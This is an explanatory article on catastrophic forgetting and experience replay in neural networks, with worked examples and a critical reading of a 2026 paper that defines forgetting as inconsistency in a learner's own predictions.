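# Experience replay and catastrophic forgetting: why replaying old data works and what it restores

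## Catastrophic forgetting and how replay works

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new data. It is the central difficulty of continual learning, which is machine learning on data that arrive in sequence, often as a series of different tasks. Experience replay, or replay, is a simple countermeasure in which the learner keeps some of its past examples and trains on them alongside the new ones. Older papers call it rehearsal. The idea is more than thirty years old, and the systematic review *Online Continual Learning* (2025) still ranks it among the most widely adopted methods.

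### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a score for each possible label, and the weights determine which scores come out for which pixels. Training is the search for good weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output on one example lies from the right answer. The quantity to minimise is the average loss over a data set of N examples:

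L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for an input and yᵢ for its correct answer. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss L fastest. Gradient descent takes small steps in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η scales each step.

With millions of examples, computing the full gradient at every step is too slow. Practitioners instead draw a small batch, perhaps ten examples or a few hundred, and use its gradient to update the model. This works if each batch is drawn at random from the whole data set, because the batch gradient then equals the full gradient on average. Each step is noisy, but the noise largely cancels over many steps. Lesort (2020) gives the usual form of this condition in *Continual Learning*, a doctoral thesis on replay, which is that most algorithms assume examples are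 independent and identically distributed. This means that every example comes from the same fixed source and none carries information about which will come next.

Shuffling a data set makes each batch a fair sample of the whole, but data in a stream arrive unshuffled. If a robot spends one week in a kitchen and the next in a garage, every batch in the second week comes only from the garage, and training follows the gradient of the garage loss alone. The obvious cure is joint training on all past and present data, and researchers usually judge replay against it. However, joint training requires keeping all the data, and Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay in Deep Learning* that the common practice of retraining from scratch whenever new data come in also wastes computation.

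### How new training undoes old

A network with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is enough to show the mechanism. Task A has one example, input (1, 1) with correct output 2. Task B has one example, input (1, 0) with correct output 0. Suppose training on A ends at the weights (1, 1), which give the correct output. Training on B alone then lowers w₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because B's second input is zero and so w₂ has no effect on B's loss. The network's output for B is now correct, but its output for A has dropped from 2 to 1.

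The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, but training on B alone never reaches them. As soon as w₁ starts to fall, the output for A drops below 2. If every batch also contains A's example, A's gradient then pushes both weights up while B's keeps pushing w₁ down, and the weights settle at (0, 2).

If g_A is the gradient of the loss on task A and g_B is the gradient on task B, a small step on B with learning rate η changes A's loss by roughly −η(g_A · g_B). A's loss therefore rises when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Right after training on A, g_A is close to zero, so the first steps on B increase A's loss very little. Forgetting builds up as the weights move away from where training on A left them.

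Catastrophic forgetting proved surprisingly severe. McCloskey and Cohen published the classic demonstration in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports their results. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more passes the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network could not answer any of the old sums. Barnes and Underwood had found in 1959 that people also forget when they learn one list of word pairs after another, but gradually.

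McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates, longer training on the first material and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes helped enough. When they presented both lists of pairs together, the network learned all the associations. It therefore had enough capacity for both lists, and the forgetting came from training on them one after the other. A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reported the same rapid loss of well-learned items in models of recognition memory. Ratcliff also found that further learning did not steadily improve the models' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

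French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise to new inputs, so it is hard to remove the forgetting without losing the generalisation. Some early findings make the problem look less severe. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that fails every test on its old material can often relearn it very quickly, so much of the "lost" knowledge may still be there in some form, although later work found cases where the loss was more severe. McRae and Hetherington found that pre-training on a random sample eliminated the interference in highly regular domains. But the problem persisted as networks grew. Thirty-five years after the addition experiment, the overview *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still described deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn continually.

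### Replay step by step

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, set out the basic algorithm in a form that many later papers share. The learner has a replay buffer, a store of fixed size for past examples, and repeats four operations:

1. Take a batch of new examples from the stream (ten, in their experiments).
2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
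3. Put the two together and take one gradient step on the combined batch.
4. Decide which of the new examples to write into the buffer, and what to overwrite.

The algorithm draws replayed examples from the buffer before adding the current batch, so they always come from earlier batches. Replay doubles the batch size and requires storage for the old examples.

Because the two batches have equal size, the step follows the average of their gradients. If the buffer's gradient is a good estimate of g_A, the old loss now changes by about −(η/2)(g_A · g_B + |g_A|²). The first term is the interference from before, at half strength. The second always lowers the old loss. It is small while the network still performs well on A and grows as the weights drift away, so the old loss can still rise until this term is large enough to offset the interference.

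The simplest rule for the fourth operation is first in, first out, where each new example replaces the oldest once the buffer is full. Programmers call this a ring buffer. It works poorly when tasks are long. With 1,000 slots and a stream of 10,000 examples of task A followed by 10,000 of task B, the buffer contains nothing from A after the first 1,000 examples of B, so replay after that only adds more training on B.

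Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of all the examples seen so far, even when the stream's length isn't known in advance. The first n examples fill the buffer's n slots. After that, example number t enters with probability n/t and, if it enters, replaces a stored example chosen at random. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, credits this basic version to Alan Waterman.

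A buffer with two slots and a stream a, b, c, d shows why. Examples a and b go straight in. Example c enters with probability 2/3 and evicts a or b with equal chance, so a and b each remain with probability 1 − (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3, the same as c. Example d enters with probability 2/4, so each stored example is evicted with probability 1/4. Examples a, b and c are then each in the buffer with probability (2/3)(3/4) = 1/2, the same as d. In general, if a buffer with n slots holds each of the first t examples with probability n/t, a stored example survives the next arrival with probability 1 − 1/(t + 1), and the product is n/(t + 1).

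In the stream of 20,000 examples above, a reservoir of 1,000 would end with about 500 from each task. After ten tasks of that length, it would hold about 100 from each. Reservoir sampling isn't designed to drop old tasks, but their share shrinks, and in a very small buffer some can disappear by chance. Chaudhry and colleagues saw this happen with 100 image classes that arrived a few at a time. With only one stored image per class, reservoir sampling scored 3.5% below a rule that guarantees every class its own slot. With three or more images per class, it was the best rule overall. They proposed a hybrid that starts as a reservoir and switches to a small first-in-first-out queue for each class when some class runs low.

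Other designs keep both kinds of store. In *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026), a ring buffer holds recent chunks of text, a reservoir holds a long-term sample, and a fixed share of each replay batch comes from each store.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers tried replay soon after they identified catastrophic forgetting. Ratcliff, Hetherington and Seidenberg, and others mixed some of the old items in with the new, which they called rehearsal. According to French's summary, every way of choosing the old items reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins tested a method for cases where the old items are no longer available. He fed random inputs through the trained network, recorded its outputs, and used these input–output pairs, which he called pseudopatterns, in place of the old items. This early form of self-generated replay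 worked, though less well than rehearsal with the real items.

The name "experience replay" comes from a different line of work, reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards and punishments. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) introduced the name and stored each experience as a quadruple: the situation, the action, the next situation, and the reward. Lin replayed experiences because some are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are harmful to repeat, so it is wasteful to use them once and throw them away.

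A year later, Lin connected replay to forgetting in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993). He described an agent that explores one part of its world for a long time and loses what it had learned about another part. Replay lets it refresh what it knew about the neglected part without going back there. Lin also warned that replay is useful only if the laws of the environment stay the same or change slowly, because otherwise old experience may mislead the agent.

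Deep reinforcement learning adopted the replay buffer in the 2010s, most famously in deep Q-networks, which learned to play video games from the screen. This buffer has been easy to confuse with the one used in continual learning ever since. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, distinguishes the two. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the buffer is a standard part of many algorithms, even when there is only one task. In continual learning, it holds samples from previous tasks to reduce forgetting.

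Brains appear to do something similar. Recordings from the rat hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories, showed that cells that fired together while the animal moved through a place tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and then reinstates them, so that the slower-learning neocortex can absorb them without disruption. The parallel is loose because, as Hayes and colleagues note, the brain replays selected fragments in highly processed form, and rats have replayed shortcuts they never took, whereas most artificial systems store and repeat raw inputs.

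### What do the old examples give back?

It was clear by 1990 that replay reduces forgetting. The method is simple, but it is less clear why it works, because a stored example could be helping the learner in several ways.

Replay may restore random order by mixing past data back into the stream, so that batches again resemble the shuffled draws that the case for gradient descent assumes. It may instead restore the gradient of the old loss, which pulls the learner towards A and is missing when it trains only on B. In that case, the order of the data matters only because it determines which gradients the learner receives. A third possibility is that replay restores information missing from the learner's state, which is everything the learner carries from one step to the next, such as its weights, the internal variables of its training algorithm and any buffer.

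In the two-weight example, a network that reached (1, 1) by learning task A has the same weights as one that happened to start there. Training on B therefore changes both identically, although only the first has learned anything it could forget. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes a related view, in which the world's laws may be fixed and it seems to change only because the agent cannot observe part of its state. On that view, a buffer helps because it stores information about the past that is relevant to the next update and that the weights alone do not record.

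## Forgetting defined as inconsistency in a learner's own predictions

Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing a learner on an old task before and after it trains on a new one. The change in accuracy combines any loss of old knowledge with any improvement that the new training brings to the old task, called backward transfer. A learner can therefore forget a lot and show no change in accuracy if it gains as much from backward transfer.

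*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of forgetting that does not depend on old tasks. Suppose a learner trains on data generated from its own predictions. The data contain nothing it did not already expect, so its predictions should not change. If they change anyway, and the changes do not cancel out over many generated datasets, the learner has lost something it knew.

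The definition is meant to separate forgetting from accuracy, since a learner can hold outdated beliefs and still score well. It should also exclude justified changes in belief and cover lost abilities as well as forgotten training examples. A digit classifier that stops recognising some handwritten fours has forgotten something, even if those fours were never in its training data.

### The learner and its simulated future

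The theory describes learning as an exchange between a learner and an environment. Each step t has three parts, and the sign ~ means "drawn at random from":

1. The learner produces an output, Y_t ~ q_f(· | Z_{t−1}, X_{t−1}), from its state and the previous observation.
2. The environment returns a new observation, X_t ~ p_e(· | H_{0:t−1}, Y_t), which may depend on the whole history H of earlier observations and outputs.
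3. The learner updates its state, Z_t ~ u(Z_{t−1}, X_t, Y_t).

For an image classifier, Y_t is the predicted label for the previous picture, and X_t contains that picture's correct label and the next picture. In reinforcement learning, Y_t is an action, and X_t contains the agent's next observation and reward. The environment can depend on the whole history, but the learner updates using only its current state and the newest data. The paper also bases its argument for replay on this restriction.

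Two functions can change the learner's state. The learning-mode update u runs during real training and may change anything, including the weights. The inference-mode update u′ may change only parts of the state that don't affect predictions, such as a counter or an unused memory buffer. This lets the learner run forward in time without learning.

Running the learner in inference mode shows what it currently expects. The learner produces outputs, its own model supplies the observations in place of the environment, and u′ makes any bookkeeping updates to its state. Repeating this indefinitely gives a probability distribution over entire future sequences, q(H^{t+1:∞} | Z_t, H_{0:t}), which Sanati and colleagues call the predictive distribution. Many learners model only part of what they observe. A classifier, for example, predicts labels but not which pictures it will see, so the pictures come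 from an outside source such as a held-out data set.

The theory compares these distributions and ignores the weights. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged. A measure of how far the weights moved would show a large change even though the learner has forgotten nothing.

### Self-consistency and the propensity to forget

The test for forgetting takes the learner through k updates on made-up data. Starting from the state Z_{t−1}, it draws an output and an observation from the learner's own model, applies the learning-mode update u as if the data were real, and repeats this k times. The state at the end has its own predictive distribution. Because the made-up data are random, another run would end in another state, so the last step is to average over all possible runs:

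q̄_k(H^{t+k:∞} | Z_{t−1}, H_{0:t−1}) = E[ q(H^{t+k:∞} | Z_{t+k−1}, H_{0:t+k−1}) ]

Sanati and colleagues name this average the k-step simulated marginalisation. A learner is k-step self-consistent if the average equals the predictive distribution it started with:

q(H^{t+k:∞} | Z_{t−1}, H_{0:t−1}) = q̄_k(H^{t+k:∞} | Z_{t−1}, H_{0:t−1})

The k-step propensity to forget measures how far the two sides differ:

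Γ_k(t) = D(q ‖ q̄_k)

D can be any suitable measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For classification and regression it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same outcome. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

A learner's predictions before and after an update need to be equal only on average, so a single update may change them a great deal. Someone who has seen a coin land heads ten times in a row will revise their view sharply when it lands tails. This is not forgetting, because they already gave tails some probability and the test uses only data drawn from the learner's own predictions.

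Some of the paper's thought experiments show that you can tell little about what a learner knows from a forgetting score of zero. A learner that never updates scores zero, and so do a memory with room for zero bits and a lookup table with unlimited room, which keeps everything. A memory with room for five bits does forget, because it has to overwrite old entries once it is full.

### Why exact Bayesian updates do not forget

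An exact Bayesian update applies Bayes' rule to a full probability distribution over hypotheses, without approximation. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads. Beliefs about θ are commonly described by a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as running counts of heads and tails. Under Beta(4, 2), the probability of heads on the next flip is 4/6 = 2/3. If the flip is heads, the belief becomes Beta(5, 2) and the probability of heads rises to 5/7. If it is tails, the belief becomes Beta(4, 3) and the probability falls to 4/7.

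If the learner samples one coin flip from its own prediction, it gets heads with probability 2/3. Its average prediction afterwards is (2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 14/21 = 2/3, the same as before.

Like this one number, the whole belief returns to its starting point on average. If π(θ) is the belief before the flip, Bayes' rule gives θπ(θ)/(2/3) after heads and (1 − θ)π(θ)/(1/3) after tails. Weighting these by their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 cancels the denominators and leaves θπ(θ) + (1 − θ)π(θ) = π(θ).

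The theorem in *Forgetting is Everywhere* generalises this cancellation. With the outputs left out of the notation, Bayes' rule for an observation x is

new belief in θ = q(x | θ) · old belief in θ / q_e(x)

where the normalising term q_e(x) is the learner's own overall probability for x. The simulated marginalisation draws x with that same probability, so q_e(x) appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor. It cancels, and summing q(x | θ) over all possible x gives 1, which leaves the old belief. The argument for k updates applies this step repeatedly. With real data the multiplier is the environment's probability for x. This generally differs from the learner's, so nothing cancels and the average belief moves. That movement is learning.

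The proof relies on five assumptions. The normalising term must exist and be finite, updates must follow Bayes' rule exactly, the simulated future must depend on the current state and not on earlier ones, and the probabilities must be regular enough to change the order of integration. The learner's future must also be a mixture over hypotheses, which in effect means that the learner draws one θ from its belief and uses it for every future coin flip.

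This last assumption affects the result. Under Beta(4, 2), a mixture gives two heads in a row a probability of (4/6)(5/7) = 0.4762, and the average after one made-up flip is also 0.4762. If future flips were instead drawn independently using the learner's current probability of heads, two heads would have a probability of (2/3)² = 0.4444 before the made-up flip and 0.4490 on average after it, so even the exact Bayesian learner would fail the test.

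The two-weight network from the introduction, which forgot task A when it trained on task B, shows what the full distribution contributes. An exact Bayesian learner that starts from a broad belief and treats the answers as noise-free would, after A, believe that w₁ + w₂ = 2 without being sure of either weight. It would then learn from task B that w₁ = 0, conclude that w₂ = 2, and solve both tasks. Its best guess after A could still be (1, 1), the same as the network's, but its state also contains the link between the two weights that it learned from A.

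In a linear regression experiment, Sanati and colleagues presented the same four data points in different orders to three learners. The exact Bayesian learner passed the self-consistency test. An approximate Bayesian learner that kept a separate uncertainty for each weight failed it, and so did a single set of weights trained by gradient descent. Neither of these two could store relationships between weights, such as w₁ + w₂ = 2. Sanati and colleagues suspect that cruder approximations forget more, but did not test this.

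The theorem shows that the Bayesian learner forgets nothing even though it changes its parameters at every step. This counts against the common assumption that changing the weights causes forgetting. Methods that penalise weight changes may therefore slow learning without protecting what the learner knows.

### A learner that fades old data but seems not to forget

A running average is an even simpler learner. It stores one number p, its probability of heads, and after each flip it moves p a tenth of the way towards the result, with x = 1 for heads and x = 0 for tails:

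p ← p + 0.1(x − p)

This is gradient descent on the squared error ½(x − p)² with a learning rate of 0.1. Each new flip multiplies the weight of every earlier one by 0.9, so a flip from 50 steps ago has about half a percent of the weight of the newest. A good definition of forgetting should apply to this rule. The paper does not discuss the rule, so the check below is derived here from the paper's definitions.

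From p = 2/3, a head moves p to 0.7 and a tail moves it to 0.6. The average after one flip sampled from the learner's own prediction is (2/3)(0.7) + (1/3)(0.6) = 2/3, unchanged. The same holds for any p and any number of self-sampled flips, because x equals p on average, so the average step is zero. The running average therefore never forgets under a test that covers only the next flip.

The failure shows up in predictions about two flips together. The learner holds a single value of p, and inference mode freezes it, so the learner treats future flips as independent and gives two heads a probability of p² = 0.4444. After the learner updates on one flip sampled from its own predictions, the average probability of two heads is (2/3)(0.7²) + (1/3)(0.6²) = 0.4467. The difference grows with more self-sampled flips, and after 40 the average is 0.5180. If the sampling continued without end, two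 thirds of the runs would become certain that the coin always lands heads, and the rest that it always lands tails. The average predicted probability of heads on a single flip would still be 2/3.

The Bayesian learner's average prediction also follows a running average, but its step shrinks with each flip. Starting from Beta(4, 2), a head moves the prediction from 2/3 to 2/3 + (1/7)(1/3) = 5/7, so the step is 1/7. The next step is 1/8, and so on. This shrinking step gives every flip equal weight, whereas a constant step gives old flips less and less weight.

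Statisticians have studied the weaker, one-prediction condition for some time. In *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021) examine sequences whose future observations all have the same distribution given the past. They show that a prediction rule produces such a sequence exactly when each prediction equals the average of the predictions that would follow it. Many simple rules meet this condition, including the running average they call exponential smoothing.

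The review *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) adds that exponential smoothing is not exchangeable, meaning that the order of the data affects its predictions. Bayesian prediction usually assumes exchangeability, so a rule can pass the one-prediction test without being Bayesian in the standard sense.

Sanati and colleagues take part of their framework from *Martingale posterior distributions* by Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), who build on this weaker condition so that they can use prediction rules without specifying a prior. A martingale is a random sequence whose next value is, on average, its current value, and the predictions of the running average form one. Sanati and colleagues require more, because their definition compares distributions over entire future sequences.

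The two-weight network raises the same difficulty. If it trains on targets made from its own outputs plus random noise, the changes to its weights cancel on average. Its output is linear in the weights, so its average output for every input stays the same. A test that looks only at average outputs would therefore not have predicted that the network would lose half of its answer to task A as soon as it trained on task B.

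### Measuring the propensity to forget in neural networks

No one can compute the simulated marginalisation of a neural network exactly, so Sanati and colleagues estimate it by cloning the network, usually 1,000 times, at a chosen moment in training. Each copy repeatedly takes an input from held-out data, draws a label from its own predictions and updates on the pair, for up to k = 40 steps. They then average the copies' predictions and compute its divergence from the original network's predictions. The copies never affect the real training run, but each measurement takes up to 40,000 extra updates.

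The algorithm appears to compare predictions one input at a time, since each copy outputs ordinary label probabilities for held-out inputs. If so, it can miss the kind of inconsistency that the running average shows, and a score near zero would not mean that a network is self-consistent. A clearly positive score is still evidence of inconsistency, because two distributions over whole sequences cannot be equal if they differ on any single prediction.

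The supervised experiments are mostly very small. One network learns a sine curve from 40 noisy points. Another, with ten hidden units, separates the two interlocking crescents of the standard "two moons" toy problem, and a third generates new points from the same crescents. In all three, the propensity to forget was above zero and rose and fell throughout training, although the data distribution stayed fixed.

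The mathematics of gradient descent helps explain why. *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (2025) uses the fact that the gradient of the log-probability is zero on average when the data come from the model itself, and shows that a step along this gradient approximates a Bayesian update to first order. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) concludes that a model's parameters form a martingale under such updates. A network's weights should therefore also stay the same on average under plain gradient descent on labels the network generates itself. Its predictions can still change on average, because they are a nonlinear function of the weights.

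The effect appears in a coin model with one weight w, which predicts heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Suppose this probability is 2/3, and the model takes one gradient step on the log loss, with a learning rate of 1, for a flip sampled from its own prediction. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, the weight is unchanged, but the predicted probability of heads falls from 0.6667 to 0.6597. For small steps, this drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

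Momentum is a second cause, because it makes each step continue part of the previous step's movement. If the learner has just trained on real data, its first updates on self-generated data keep moving the weights in the direction set by the real data. The predictions then shift on average. This counts as forgetting under the definition, even though the shift may come from real information that the weights have not yet fully absorbed. In the sine-curve experiments, the measured forgetting rose with the amount of momentum and oscillated.

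Sanati and colleagues also trained a network on the two crescents one after the other, as two tasks. Across four runs with different random starting points, the propensity to forget, Γ, spiked when the second task began. They take this as confirmation that the measure behaves as it should. The timing supports them, but this is only one toy problem, and a spike in Γ does not directly measure how much the network forgot about the first crescent.

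*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) measures that loss directly. It computes how far the network's predictions on the old task's data have moved since it finished learning that task, as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. When a network has fully learned the old task and trains with the usual classification loss, this divergence exactly equals the increase in loss on the old task. The divergence depends on the new data that the network actually trained on, whose effect Sanati and colleagues deliberately exclude from their measure. The two measures can therefore disagree, since a network with a high propensity to forget might train on harmless new data, while one with a low propensity might train on data that contradict everything it learned.

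### Does some forgetting help?

One of the paper's main empirical claims is that moderate forgetting makes training more efficient. Sanati and colleagues measure efficiency, or how quickly the training loss falls, as the inverse of the area under the loss curve. When they varied momentum and network size on the sine-curve task, the most efficient setting in each case had a propensity to forget above zero. The most efficient momentum was 0.9. Forgetting rose with network size until the network had about as many parameters as the task needed, then fell.

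Larger batches made training more efficient and reduced forgetting, though forgetting stopped falling at a batch size of about ten, a quarter of the training set. Less noise in the data made training more efficient but increased forgetting. In the largest supervised comparison, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, two kinds of convolutional network, which are designed for images, forgot much more than two simpler models but were more accurate.

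Sanati and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs forgetting to adapt efficiently, but their experiments support a weaker claim. Momentum, network size and architecture directly affect both learning speed and Γ, so the best setting can have a positive Γ even if the forgetting itself isn't useful. The batch-size result fits this reading, because learning improved as forgetting fell. A stronger test would reduce a network's inconsistency while holding fixed everything else that affects its learning speed. The paper leaves the effect of raising self-consistency to later work.

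### Whether only exact Bayes never forgets

Exact Bayesian updates take far too much computation for large networks, so it matters whether a less demanding rule could pass the same test. Sanati and colleagues list the search for non-Bayesian learners that do not forget as future work. Their thought experiments already include trivial ones, such as a learner that never updates. The useful question is whether a rule can learn well and never forget while using less computation than exact Bayes.

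Two of the other thought experiments come closer. In one, a learner updates only on even-numbered steps, so it cannot forget on odd-numbered ones. In the other, a learner picks one of several update rules at random each time, and Sanati and colleagues judge that it does not forget either. This is true if every rule is self-consistent, but not if the rules drift in the same direction, because their average then drifts too.

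Exact Bayesian updating is not the only rule that learns without forgetting under this definition. Suppose that after each flip, the learner's new belief is an equal mixture of its old belief and the Bayesian update. Starting from Beta(4, 2), a head raises its predicted probability of heads from 0.667 to 0.690, whereas the full update would raise it to 0.714. When the learner generates the flips from its own predictions, the Bayesian update equals the old belief on average, so the mixture does too. The mixture therefore passes the test for any number of steps, including for joint predictions. It has little practical value, because computing it requires the exact Bayesian update.

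A more troubling case is a rule that satisfies the definition exactly while destroying most of what the learner knew. Suppose that a learner with the belief Beta(4, 2) draws one value of θ at random from that belief and is certain from then on that this is the coin's true bias. Averaged over the draw, its predictions are unchanged. The probability of heads is still 2/3, the probability of two heads is still 0.4762, and Γ_k is zero for every k. In any single run, though, the learner has lost its uncertainty, has probably settled on a wrong value and can never correct it. The definition misses this loss because it averages over random changes and detects only those that push predictions in a consistent direction.

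## The argument that replay restores the update condition

Sanati and colleagues also use their theory to explain why replay works. They argue that many learning algorithms break the update condition and that replay makes up for this. The condition requires a learner's next state to depend only on its current state and current input. Mathematicians call a process with this property Markov.

### The derivation and the appendix on replay

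The condition first appears where the paper derives its self-consistency test. One round of the test has four random parts: the output Y_t, the simulated observation X_t, the new state Z_t and the predicted future H^{t+1:∞}. The chain rule splits their joint probability into a product of factors, each of which may still depend on the full history H_{0:t−1}.

Sanati and colleagues then assume that the learner has no access to that history. In the equations this becomes four independences:

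- The output depends only on the current state and the latest observation.
- The simulated observation depends only on the current state and the output.
- The next state depends only on the current state, the observation and the output, which is the update condition.
- Given the new state, the predicted future does not depend on the earlier state.

The history then drops out of the first three factors, and averaging over all possible outputs, observations and new states gives

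q̄₁ = ∫ q(H^{t+1:∞} | Z_t, H_{0:t}) · u(Z_t | Z_{t−1}, X_t, Y_t) · q_e(X_t | Y_t, Z_{t−1}) · q_f(Y_t | Z_{t−1}, X_{t−1}) dX_t dY_t dZ_t

The test compares this one-step average with the learner's original predictions. For k steps, the same reasoning applies at each step, and the predicted future must not depend on any intermediate state once the final state is given.

A later appendix, "The Need for Replay", focuses on two of these requirements, the update condition and the independence of the predicted future from earlier states. It states that many learning algorithms violate them in practice, and that consistent updates then require access to past data or past states. It describes replay as "an empirical solution" because replay includes past observations in the current observation, which reduces the learner's dependence on earlier states and on the history.

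The entire argument is two paragraphs long. It includes no example of an algorithm that violates the requirements, no theorem about replay, and no experiment designed to test it. The main text nevertheless cites it as a reason why replay improves continual learning.

The argument also fits awkwardly with the paper's own definitions. Sanati and colleagues define a learner as having an update rule that takes in only the current state, observation and output, so no learner that meets the definition can break the update condition. The predicted future meets its requirement by definition too, because it comes from running the learner forward from its current state. An algorithm can violate these requirements only if its description leaves out part of its state, and the paper's list of what a state may contain includes optimiser variables and replay buffers.

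The appendix does not make clear which description is meant. The next three subsections therefore give this report's own assessment, applying Sanati and colleagues' definitions to simple learners to see what the argument can support.

### Plain gradient descent meets the condition and still forgets

The simplest case is gradient descent on one new example at a time, with a fixed learning rate:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(θ_{t−1}; x_t, y_t)

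The weights θ are the whole state. The right-hand side of the update rule contains only the current weights and the current example, so the update condition holds exactly. Predictions of the future also depend only on the current weights.

This learner still forgets. The two-weight network from the introduction lost half of its answer to task A when it trained on task B by this same rule. The learner also forgets in Sanati and colleagues' sense, since the one-weight coin model shifted its average prediction after one step on a flip it had generated itself. In real networks, *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026), a study of how an optimiser's history affects forgetting in language models, found substantial forgetting under plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such history. Even a learner that sets all its weights to zero after every example, and so remembers nothing, would fully meet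 the condition.

Breaking the condition need not cause forgetting. A network that keeps every example on disk and retrains from scratch on all of them whenever a new one arrives is doing joint training, the standard by which researchers judge every other method. Yet if we count only the weights as its state, its next state depends on the entire history, which violates the condition as severely as possible.

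The derivation shows why the condition cannot support the appendix's conclusion. Its first line uses the same symbol for the learner's original predictions, made with frozen weights, and for the future it would produce if it kept learning from its own outputs. If the two were always equal, the four independences would imply that every learner is self-consistent, including plain gradient descent, which Sanati and colleagues find is not. The derivation makes sense only as a construction of the average q̄₁, and it does not establish that this average matches the original predictions. The paper proves that match only for exact Bayesian updates, which need further assumptions.

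### The right update depends on the history

A better argument starts with two networks that learn different tasks but end with the same weights. Each network has two weights. The first starts at (0, 0) and learns task A, where the input (1, 1) has the answer 2. Gradient descent takes it to (1, 1). The second starts at (2, 0) and learns a task where the input (1, −1) has the answer 0, and it also ends at (1, 1).

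Both networks then train on task B, which has input (1, 0) and answer 0. The only weights that solve both B and the old task are (0, 2) for the first network and (0, 0) for the second. Training on B alone moves both networks to (0, 1), which solves neither old task.

So the correct next weights depend on past data as well as on the current weights and the new example. Gradient descent on the new example leaves out the past data, which is why the network forgets. The correct update therefore requires the dependence on history that the appendix treats as the fault.

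Replay restores the update condition. Each network now has a buffer containing its old example, and each step follows the average of the old and new gradients, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of half the squared error. The first step takes both networks from (1, 1) to (0.95, 1), because both still answer their old example correctly and only the new example's gradient is nonzero. At the second step the two networks have the same weights and see the same new example, but their buffers differ, so the first moves to (0.905, 1.0025) and the second to (0.905, 0.9975). With enough steps, the first approaches (0, 2) and the second approaches (0, 0).

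Described by its weights alone, then, plain gradient descent satisfied the update condition, and adding replay made it fail.

### Two ways to keep the books

The condition holds again once the description includes the buffer, and there are two places to put it.

The learner state can include the buffer, so that it consists of the weights and the stored examples, and the input is only the new example. The update draws some stored examples at random, takes a gradient step on the combined batch and decides whether to store the new example. With reservoir sampling, the state also needs a count of the examples seen so far, because a new example's chance of entering the buffer depends on it. The next state then depends only on the current state, the new example and the random draws. But the condition also held for the network without a buffer, so replay has not restored it. Replay has changed what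 the state contains, which now includes information about task A that the weights had lost.

This is also the standard treatment outside the debate over replay. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, say that a training procedure has memory if the distribution of its next weight change, given the current weights and batch, still depends on the history. They add that the update can be independent of the history "by construction" if the state includes the optimiser's variables, the data order and any stored examples.

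Alternatively, the old examples can be part of the input, as in the appendix. The state is then only the weights, and each observation X_t contains the new example and a batch of old ones. The next weights depend on the current weights and this enlarged observation, so the update condition holds. Something outside the learner must store the old examples, which the formalism allows during real training because the environment may depend on the whole history.

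During the test for forgetting, however, the simulated observation may depend only on the current state and output. A batch of real past examples depends on the history, and the weights do not determine which examples it contains. Moving the buffer into the input therefore satisfies the update condition but violates the requirement on simulated observations. Replaying examples that the model generates from its own weights would avoid this conflict, but those examples can contain only information still stored in the weights.

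Sanati and colleagues' measure may not even credit replay with reducing forgetting. Take the running-average coin learner and let it split each step equally between a new flip x and a stored flip m:

p ← p + 0.05(x − p) + 0.05(m − p)

If p is 2/3 and x comes from the learner's own prediction, the term with x averages to zero. If the buffer contains only heads, the term with m adds 0.05 × 1/3, so the predicted probability of heads rises on average from 0.6667 to 0.6833. Without the buffer, the average would not change. The learner is correctly learning from evidence it had not yet fully used, but the test counts any average change as forgetting. Replay leaves the average unchanged only when the fraction of heads in the buffer equals the learner's predicted probability of heads.

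The measure also treats the buffer oddly. Sanati and colleagues state that the predictive distribution represents buffer entries that later training will use. But that distribution comes from running the learner with its prediction function frozen, so two learners with the same weights and different buffers make identical predictions until the next real update. The difference between their buffers appears only in the simulated training.

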